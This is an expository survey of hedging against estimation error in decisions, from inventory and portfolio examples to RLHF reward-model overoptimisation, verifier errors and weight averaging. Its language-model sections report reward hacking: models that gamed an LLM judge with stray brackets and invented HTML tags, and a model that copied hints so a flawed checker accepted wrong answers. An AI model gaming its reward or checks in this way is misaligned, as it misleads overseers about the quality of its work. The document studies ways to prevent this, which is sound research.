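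The decision-maker typically has n past observations, such as daily demand or monthly returns. The simplest approach is sample average approximation (SAA), which treats those n outcomes as the only possible ones, each equally likely, and picks the decision with the highest average reward. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, note that the SAA decision approaches the best decision as n grows. With a moderate n, small changes in the data can produce large changes in the decision, especially for portfolios.

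Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against other distributions that resemble the sample. One version picks the decision x that maximises

min over Q of [average reward of x under Q + (1/d) × distance of Q from the sample].

An imaginary opponent chooses the distribution Q to make the reward as low as possible, but faces a penalty for moving away from the sample. A larger d lowers the penalty and makes the decision more cautious. As d approaches 0, the decision becomes the sample optimum. Another version replaces the penalty with a fixed set of distributions from which the opponent must choose. Bertsimas and colleagues used all the distributions that a standard statistical test would not reject given the data. In their inventory and portfolio experiments, this method was much more stable than SAA in small and moderate samples, with comparable or better performance. In large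 samples, the two methods gave similar results.

If the set of distributions contains the true one with 95% probability, the true average result will be at least as good as the worst-case forecast with at least that probability. This protects against the disappointment of the optimiser's curse. But Lam (2021) points out in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that a safe forecast doesn't imply a better decision.

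### A small hedge reduces variance cheaply

Suppose a shop buys an item for $5, sells it for $10 and throws away whatever it doesn't sell. Daily demand has an exponential distribution, so low demand is common and very high demand is rare, and the mean is 100 units. The most profitable order is

mean demand × ln(price / cost),

or about 69 units, which earns $153 a day on average.

The shop knows the shape of the distribution but has to estimate the mean from n past days. Without hedging, it puts the sample mean into the formula. To hedge, it allows for a true mean up to a fraction d above or below the sample mean and plans for the worst case, which is the low end, so it orders a fraction d less. A shop that planned for the best case would order a fraction d more.

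If the sample mean happens to be exactly 100, ordering 5% less lowers average profit by 0.2% and the variance of daily profit by 11%. Ordering 10% less lowers them by 0.8% and 22%. Doubling the hedge therefore doubles the reduction in variance but quadruples the reduction in average profit.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) proved in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that this pattern holds for smooth problems with a single best decision. When d is small, the variance of the reward on new data changes in proportion to d, while the bias that hedging adds lowers the mean reward in proportion to d². The mean reward is almost flat near the best decision but the variance usually isn't, so a small step away lowers the mean very little and usually changes the variance much more.

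They estimated both effects by repeatedly resampling real data. For a portfolio of ten industry groups, based on 50 months of returns, a moderate hedge cut the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. But every hedge lowered expected utility, even though 50 months is very little data for ten assets. For a statistical model of 569 breast cancer cases, a small hedge cut the variance by 33% and improved the average fit by 1.1%. Choosing sets to contain the true distribution with 90% to 99% confidence, as is commonly recommended, produced very conservative portfolios.

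### The better direction depends on the problem

A hedge can raise the mean because the decision depends on a random sample. The shop orders too little after a run of slow days and too much after a run of busy ones, and both mistakes cost money. A hedge changes the size of these mistakes and the cost of each. With this effect included, a small d changes the average reward by approximately

ρd/(2n) − Cd².

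C is positive and comes from the bias, while ρ comes from the sampling mistakes and can have either sign. The best setting is d = ρ/(4Cn), which gains ρ²/(16Cn²). Since d has the same sign as ρ, the best adjustment is towards the worst case when ρ is positive and towards the best case when ρ is negative. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) uses this expansion to show that some small adjustment beats the sample optimum on average unless ρ is zero.

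Whether the shop should order slightly more or slightly less than the formula recommends depends on its profit margin. If the shop orders k times the sample mean, sampling errors reduce its average profit by an amount roughly proportional to k²e^(−k)/n. The k² appears because a larger multiple magnifies errors in the sample mean. The e^(−k) is the probability of selling out, and an error in the order matters less when the shop rarely sells out. This loss is largest at k = 2, which the formula recommends when the price is 7.4 times the cost. A shop with a lower margin should therefore order slightly less than the formula recommends, and a shop with a higher margin slightly more.

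The table gives exact results for a price of $10. The shortfall is the average daily profit that the unhedged shop loses because it doesn't know the true mean.

| Unit cost | Days of data | Shortfall without hedging | Best adjustment to the order | Gain from the adjustment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $5 | 10 | $11.62 | 6.2% less | $0.46 |
| $5 | 100 | $1.20 | 0.6% less | $0.005 |
| $0.10 | 10 | $12.64 | 12.9% more | $1.50 |
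| $0.10 | 100 | $1.08 | 1.3% more | $0.02 |

With ten times as much data, the shortfall falls to about a tenth, but the gain falls to nearly a hundredth.

The shape of demand matters as well as the margin. Gotoh and colleagues simulated a shop with a price of 10, a cost of 9 and 30 observations of demand, which was usually a little above 250 but occasionally far below it. Over 5,000 simulated datasets, the sample optimum earned 189 on average and an order adjusted towards the best case earned 193, while no worst-case adjustment beat the sample optimum. The figure of 193 must be slightly too high, because no order can average more than 190.9 with the demand they describe. But direct calculation supports the direction of the result. The sample optimum is any order between the third- and fourth-lowest observed demands, which earn 184.1 and 188.5 on average, while ordering the sixth-lowest earns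 189.9.

Gotoh and colleagues proved that, for small adjustments, leaning towards the best case always makes the average reward more sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution. It can also be hard to tell whether to lean towards the best case or the worst. When they estimated the best setting by resampling, they got the direction right in only 49% of datasets with 15 observations, no better than chance, and in 88% of datasets with 30.

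### Why Lam's theorem doesn't contradict this

Lam's paper appeared a day after the first version of this result and seems to contradict it. Lam proved that in smooth problems with plenty of data, neither DRO nor the usual penalties can achieve a smaller optimality gap (the reward lost by not making the best decision) than the sample optimum.

For a decision that consists of one number, such as an order, Lam's argument starts by writing the error in the decision as approximately Y/√n + dK. Y is random sampling error, and K is how far each unit of hedging moves the decision. The gap is proportional to the square of this error:

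Y²/n + 2dKY/√n + d²K².

The sample optimum has only the first term. The last term is always a loss, and the middle one is as likely to help as to hurt. If d shrinks faster than 1/√n as data accumulate, the first term dominates and hedging makes no difference at this level of precision. If d shrinks more slowly, the last term dominates and hedging does worse. If d shrinks at exactly that rate, hedging makes the gap larger on average and more variable. The sample optimum is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants a small gap and dislikes extra risk.

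This approximation leaves out terms smaller than 1/n, including the gain that Gotoh and colleagues found. Their best d is proportional to 1/n and their gain to 1/n². Lam also derives an improvement of this size in the average gap but considers it negligible, and Gotoh and colleagues themselves call it modest at best. The two results are compatible because hedging can give a small gain in a moderate sample, but that gain shrinks faster than the gap as the sample grows.

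Lam adds that the middle term is larger than the gain. With a cost of $5 and ten days of data, ordering 6.2% less raises the shop's average profit by $0.46 a day. But for a shop with only one sample, luck matters more than this average improvement, because the adjustment lowers expected profit by about $2.90 if the sample mean is 80 and raises it by about $2.70 if the sample mean is 120.

### Where hedging can gain more

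Lam's theorem requires the average reward to vary smoothly around the best decision. The simulated shop with a cost of 9 breaks this condition because its best order is 250, and demand just above 250 is 54 times as likely as demand just below it. Even small errors therefore have very different consequences depending on whether the shop orders too little or too much, and a suitable adjustment can remove much of the shortfall at any sample size. Lam also mentions non-smooth problems in which the sample optimum's gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and some forms of DRO can speed this up to 1/n.

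Small samples are another exception. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty*, Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang (2025) simulated a manufacturer that makes some goods in advance and can make more, at extra cost, once it sees demand. They compared SAA with two robust methods, averaging results over 50 trials at each sample size. One method estimates only mean demand and the average deviation from it, and guards against every distribution over a given range of demand that shares both values. The other guards against distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the sample, and reduces that distance as data accumulate.

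The method based on the mean and deviation earned the most in small samples, because a few observations give a more reliable estimate of these two numbers than of a whole distribution. As the sample grew, both SAA and the Wasserstein method overtook it, because its set of distributions never narrows much with more data. The method therefore remains cautious even when the manufacturer knows demand well.

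The Wasserstein method also beat SAA at every sample size tested. It may not do so in much larger samples, because the distance shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the rate at which Lam's formula predicts a small loss.

Papavassilopoulos and colleagues report a far larger advantage over a model that assumes all levels of demand are equally likely. With ten observations of demand skewed towards low values, both robust methods earned about 141% more than that model. Most of this gain comes from avoiding the wrong assumption, which SAA doesn't rely on either. When demand was uniform, the model was optimal by design, and the method based on the mean and deviation earned noticeably less.

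The theorem also assumes many observations for each quantity in the decision, and investors with large portfolios rarely have them. To find the least risky mix of 500 shares, an investor must estimate 125,250 variances and covariances, often from only a few years of returns. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, showed that a ban on short selling (holding a negative amount of a share) can reduce a portfolio's true risk even when the least risky portfolio contains short positions. The ban works as a kind of shrinkage because it has the same effect as lowering some of the largest estimated covariances, which are the ones most likely to be too high.

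A constraint can reduce risk on average even if it excludes the best portfolio weight, as an example with a single share shows. Suppose risk is lowest when the share makes up −10% of the portfolio, and the investor's estimate of this weight has a normal error with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The extra risk is proportional to the squared distance of the chosen weight from −10%. This squared distance averages 0.25 if the investor follows the estimate, but 0.13 if the investor replaces every negative estimate with zero. With a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same rule raises the average from 0.0025 to 0.010.

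## Does restraint against a learned reward improve language models?

A language model has far more options than a shop choosing one number or an investor choosing a few hundred. People can rate only a tiny share of its possible answers to a single question, so developers train it against a learned estimate of people's ratings. The optimiser's curse should therefore be severe.

### Training on human preferences

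Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate good answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the usual assumption is that

probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

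An answer should win 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 95% of the time when it leads by 3.

In the last step, developers train the language model π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model from the first step, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

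π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Each extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. At the lower value, a small scoring error can determine which answer the model gives. This risk grows during training because the reward model learned from the reference policy's answers, which the new answers resemble less and less.

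### When the true score falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far this training can go before it makes the model worse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against these proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

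Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The gold score followed the curve

d × (a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, and

d × (a − b d)

for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, a larger b means that the proxy's errors catch up sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

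When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty therefore gave a higher gold score than training for too long, but no higher than stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping at the right time also requires knowing when the gold score peaks, which is easy with a gold model but hard with real people.

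Since the gold score fell, the proxies must have had a more harmful kind of error than random noise, such as large overestimates of unusual answers. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score brings on average a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the weight used in shrinkage. That fraction is half if the true reward and the noise have equal variances. With this kind of noise, more optimisation never hurts, and restraint could only reduce the gain.

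Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

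How far a model should move depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

The KL budget should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit about equally well. The square root of M explained only 80%. They found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which developers couldn't do in practice.

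Their proof also indicates that a KL limit is unnecessary when the proxy equals the correct posterior mean of the true reward. They use such a proxy to show that the gain is achievable. A larger KL budget then can't lower the average true reward, just as pessimism can't improve on a correct posterior mean in a one-shot choice.

### Combining several reward models

A KL penalty is the same for all policy changes of the same size, whether or not the reward model scores the new outputs reliably. Disagreement among several reward models is a more specific sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The mean isn't conservative, because one model that scores an output far too high can raise it.

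Ten reward models might disagree about one answer, with eight scoring it 8 and two scoring it 0, while all ten score a rival answer 6. The disputed answer has the higher mean, 6.4 to 6, but the rival has the higher minimum, 6 to 0. The disputed scores have a variance of 10.24, so subtracting even a tenth of the variance from each mean also puts the rival ahead. Using either of these cautious rules avoids a bad answer if the two low scores reflect a real flaw, but loses 0.4 points if the disputed answer is truly worth 6.4 and the rival 6.

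Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from a single formula,

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the reward models' scores. This is distributionally robust optimisation with an opponent who changes the weights on the models, and β sets the penalty for departing from equal weights. A large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

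For the disputed answer, the formula gives 5.8 with β = 10 and 0.8 with β = 0.5. The variance rule with β = 0.5 gives −3.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores, so this rule can be too pessimistic when the models' scores form two separate groups. A small ensemble also measures disagreement poorly. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

According to Hahami and colleagues, pessimistic ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors in earlier experiments, but the minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was small or its members made similar mistakes. Similar mistakes are also a problem for the variance rule, because if all ten models overrate long answers, they agree with one another and the penalty disappears. Ensembles also take extra memory and computing power, according to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial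 Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which looks for a less demanding way to measure the uncertainty of an existing reward model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO. Its method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate policy on each, using small add-on sets of weights to save computing resources. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after correcting for each policy's scale, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

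Take two policies and three possible answers, and ignore the scale correction:

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

Neither policy ranks B first, but PEPO does because both policies give it a reasonably high probability. To produce an answer, PEPO draws one from a single policy. It accepts that answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. In this example PEPO accepts 40% of draws, and it would need more draws if the policies disagreed more.

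Barla and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of prompts and answers, PEPO needs only single-policy coverage, like the pessimistic learners in offline reinforcement learning, while DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had a similar advantage, but their guarantees required some knowledge of the model that wrote the dataset's answers, which developers often lack when that model belongs to another company. PEPO consistently improved on DPO in tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

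### Restraints that don't limit distance

Some remedies let the model move far from the reference policy but steer it away from places where the reward is likely to be wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that many such errors are sharp peaks, where a trivial change to an answer, such as odd formatting, greatly raises its score. Their method maximises

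average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)².

The gradient measures how strongly the average reward responds to small changes in the model's weights. Penalising it steers training towards flatter regions. The argument that flat regions have more accurate rewards assumes that the true reward varies smoothly between similar answers. Training could still settle in a flat region where the learned reward is wrong.

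They compared this method with a KL penalty and with no restraint, using Qwen 2.5 models on a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed reference answer.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
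| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. Gao and colleagues' results would suggest a smaller gain, since every run here used early stopping, including the unrestrained one. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each restraint, while the unrestrained run had no such setting to tune. GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge, so the win rates measure agreement with it rather than with people.

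The whole process was repeated twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty's advantage was clearest when the reward model was less accurate. With the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better.

A reset replaces the reference policy with the current model, so the KL penalty starts again from zero. On a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for one small model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for another. For the largest Qwen model tested, the rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%.

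Lowering β didn't produce the same improvement as resets, even though in theory the best policy after i rounds is the same as the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/i. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the training that continues in each round after the reward levels off. This training made the gradient smaller and the reward model more accurate on the current model's answers, so the next round began with more accurate rewards.

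Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also consider the KL penalty too restrictive, because it acts on the probability of every word. They trained a reward model to keep only the features of an answer that predict people's preferences. Measured by these features, answers that exploited the reward model were extreme outliers compared with the starting model's answers. Penalising these outliers leaves the language model free to change its wording, and it improved win rates over using the new reward model alone. They prove that this outlier penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

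Another option is to repair the reward model instead of restraining the language model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is likely to produce. If one answer in a pair has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair's weight is 3 × 2 = 6. The method needs no new ratings and outperformed standard RLHF and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. As the language model moves further from its starting point, the weights become very uneven and the estimates noisier, so limiting the distance still has some value.

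### Why drawing more answers can hurt

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the language model, but it can still over-optimise the learned reward. For example, a model might answer a question correctly 10% of the time. The reward model gives correct answers 1 point and nearly all wrong answers 0. One answer in a thousand is wrong but has a feature that earns it 2 points.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
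|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 44 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

At first, extra draws mainly help to find a correct answer. After about 44 draws, the sample almost certainly contains one, and further draws mainly raise the chance of finding a misleading answer. The reward model scores 99.9% of answers correctly, but a large enough sample will include some that it scores incorrectly.

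Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this decline is a general risk. They measured the reward model's accuracy by ε², its average squared error on the base model's answers. They measured coverage by C, which is the average, over a better policy's answers, of how many times more likely that policy makes each answer than the base model does. If the better policy always gives an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. In the worst case, any method that relies on the reward model falls short of the better policy by at least

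¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.125. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can come close to this limit if none of the better policy's answers are too rare in the base model. It can fall short if C is small only on average, and in either case a large N can ruin its performance.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for a policy that gives each answer the probability

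π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws candidates from the base model and accepts or rejects them at random so that the accepted answers approximately follow this distribution. Extra candidates improve the approximation, but they don't push the choice any further towards the highest score.

In the example, the pessimistic rule with β = 0.1 gives a correct answer 98% of the time, and drawing more candidates doesn't change this. Misleading answers become about 20 times as common as in the base model but still make up only 2% of the output. Even with the best β, a KL penalty gives only 63% correct answers, because an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score under that penalty and only linearly under the pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule's accuracy still depends on β, falling to 89% at β = 0.01 and to 55% at β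 = 0.2, where it keeps too many of the ordinary wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues found the predicted pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's rose and levelled off. In several tests, InferenceTimePessimism also reached a higher reward than best-of-N with an untuned N. Someone who could tune N against the true results would gain less from InferenceTimePessimism, as in the example, where the best N already gives 95%.

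### When a program checks the answers

For mathematics and coding, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. Such a check is harder to exploit than a learned reward, so there is less reason to stay near the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for these tasks in 2025, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. Liu and colleagues introduced reference resets the same year. They kept the penalty but reset the reference policy whenever the reward stopped improving, so that the penalty wouldn't come to outweigh the reward. Comparing these projects can't isolate the effect of the penalty, because they differed in too many other ways.

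Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of a learned reward by training the same models on GSM8K with answers checked either by a program or by a small language model that saw the correct solution and graded each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Restraint | Program, 0.5 billion parameters | Program, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
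|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. The smaller model started at 3%, so it probably had to change a great deal to do well. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing to far below its score before training. Models trained without the penalty learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the right answer. The penalty's 3.5-point gain for the smaller model with the judge is less certain, because results varied by several points between runs.

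The gradient penalty helped in all four cases, so restraint was useful even with the program's reward. That reward included points for putting the answer in the required format, which is easier to learn than mathematics, and unrestrained training focused too much on the format. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. On the hardest fifth of questions, accuracy fell from 15.2% after 250 training steps to 14.3% after 1,000 without the penalty, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it.

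### What a KL penalty can't correct

A program can also accept wrong answers, for example when faulty code happens to pass the available tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied training with a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and rewards both equally. In their idealised version of training, starting from the reference policy, a KL penalty guarantees that

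KL distance ≤ (1 − initial acceptance rate) / β,

and that the probability of an accepted error changes by at most √(KL distance / 2). If the checker initially accepts 60% of answers and β is 10, the KL distance stays below 0.04 and the probability of an accepted error can rise by at most 14 percentage points. The same limit applies to correct answers, which also can't become more than 14 points more likely. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but not whether it moves towards correct answers.

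The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. All accepted answers to a prompt earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. If the reference policy gives 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, the best policy can approach 50% correct answers but never exceed that. This is still better than the reference policy, and training without a penalty can end much lower.

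Moya and colleagues showed how far a model's accuracy can fall below its checker's acceptance rate, using a language model of about half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected, then used reinforcement learning. After this training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the accepted answers were correct.

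They also proved that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Two worlds could exist in which the checker accepts the same answers, but the correct ones in the first world are the errors in the second. The training records would be identical, so a method would make the same changes in both, and any change that reduced errors in one world would reduce correct answers in the other. This applies to both KL and gradient penalties. In one of their simulations, accepted errors became more common despite a gradient penalty. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds across all tasks, so it is consistent with the gains that Ackermann and colleagues measured on particular tasks.

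More information about which answers are correct removes the obstacle. Moya and colleagues checked some or all accepted answers against the truth and added a correction to each update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed any part of the correction that would have slowed the growth in acceptance. On the digit task, 97.2% of test answers were correct when they checked every accepted answer during training, and 95.2% when they checked a quarter.

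## Does staying close to the pretrained weights improve accuracy?

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model's outputs. Developers can also limit how far training moves the weights from their pretrained values, by freezing most of them, averaging the new weights with the old, or allowing only simple changes. These limits often preserve skills that ordinary fine-tuning would erode. Some have also raised accuracy on the new task, while others have lowered it.

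### How fine-tuning distorts features

In an image classifier, the lower layers turn an image into features, such as shapes and textures, and the output layer turns the features into a label. To adapt a pretrained classifier to new labels, developers usually attach an untrained output layer and then train all the weights at once. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how this can damage good features. The untrained output layer makes large errors at first, and training changes the lower layers to compensate. This changes the features mainly for images similar to the training images. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it works poorly on other images.

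Suppose a pretrained layer computes the feature x₁ + x₂, the right answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), and x₂ is zero in every training example. The output layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at zero. If only v can change, it rises to 2 and the model is right for every input. If the pretrained layer can change too, training in tiny steps ends with v at 1.25 and the feature at 1.6x₁ + x₂. The model's answer is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never rises above 1.25 during training.

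The remedy is to train the output layer alone, then train the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when the second step begins, so no error remains and the feature stays intact. In real networks, Kumar and colleagues found that this two-step method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. They compared the methods on ten pairs of datasets, each with one test set like the training data and one shifted set, such as sketches instead of photographs.

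| Training method | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| All layers at once | 85% | 59% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | about 86% | about 69% |

Freezing the lower layers lowered accuracy by 2 points on familiar data and raised it by 7 points on shifted data, while the two-step method raised it on both. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate on shifted data than training only the output layer when the pretrained features were weaker or the shifted images closely resembled the training images.

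### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy leaves the training alone and changes the model afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed using the weights

(1 − α) × weights before fine-tuning + α × weights after fine-tuning.

In this method, called WiSE-FT, an α of 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model and an α of 0 gives the original. The researchers' main tests used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, which can classify images without further training. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on ImageNet and five datasets with shifted distributions.

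| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Output layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Output layer fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned, then averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging raised the target score by 0.6 points and the shifted score by 8.3 when all the layers had been fine-tuned, but it lowered the target score by 1.5 points when only the output layer had been. Using the test results to choose the best α for each column adds only 0.3 to 0.5 points to the last row, so the gains don't depend on choosing α that way. On six other image datasets, averaging raised the target score by 0.7 to 2.8 points. On six further kinds of shift, it raised the shifted score by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered the target score by at most 0.3.

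Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned weights. This is surprising because averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than guessing, but a fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained one. The two models also make different mistakes. In the simpler case where only the output layer differs, each model tends to be more confident on the kind of image it handles better, so the average often agrees with the model that is right. Penalizing distance from the original weights during training never matched the best averaged models.

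Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy on shifted data. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured how much better a model did on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. For pretrained models, this advantage peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank, often to nothing, even while accuracy on both kinds of data rose.

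Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied averaging to language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to give answers that a reward model scored highly. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved and then declined. Early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank updates and several other restraints all recovered some of the lost ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging the weights from before and after preference training gave nearly the best trade-off at every strength. On two of three benchmarks, it beat retraining on samples of the original pretraining data.

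Averaging only the lowest third of the layers raised both the reward and the older abilities. Lin and colleagues suggest that many tasks share these layers' basic features, such as representations of words. They therefore gave each third of the network its own α, chosen to maximise reward. For Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly available chat model, this raised the win rate in a GPT-4 evaluation from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. For a second model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, but reading and translation again improved. These gains are relative to the preference-trained models, and the method didn't entirely remove the alignment tax.

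### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 update trains only 131,072 numbers. Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory, and reduced forgetting is a side benefit.

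*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of new programming problems and LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. On three older tests of common sense and science, full fine-tuning averaged 54.5% and LoRA 61.7%. Full fine-tuning has the higher weighted average only if programming counts for more than about 65% of the total.

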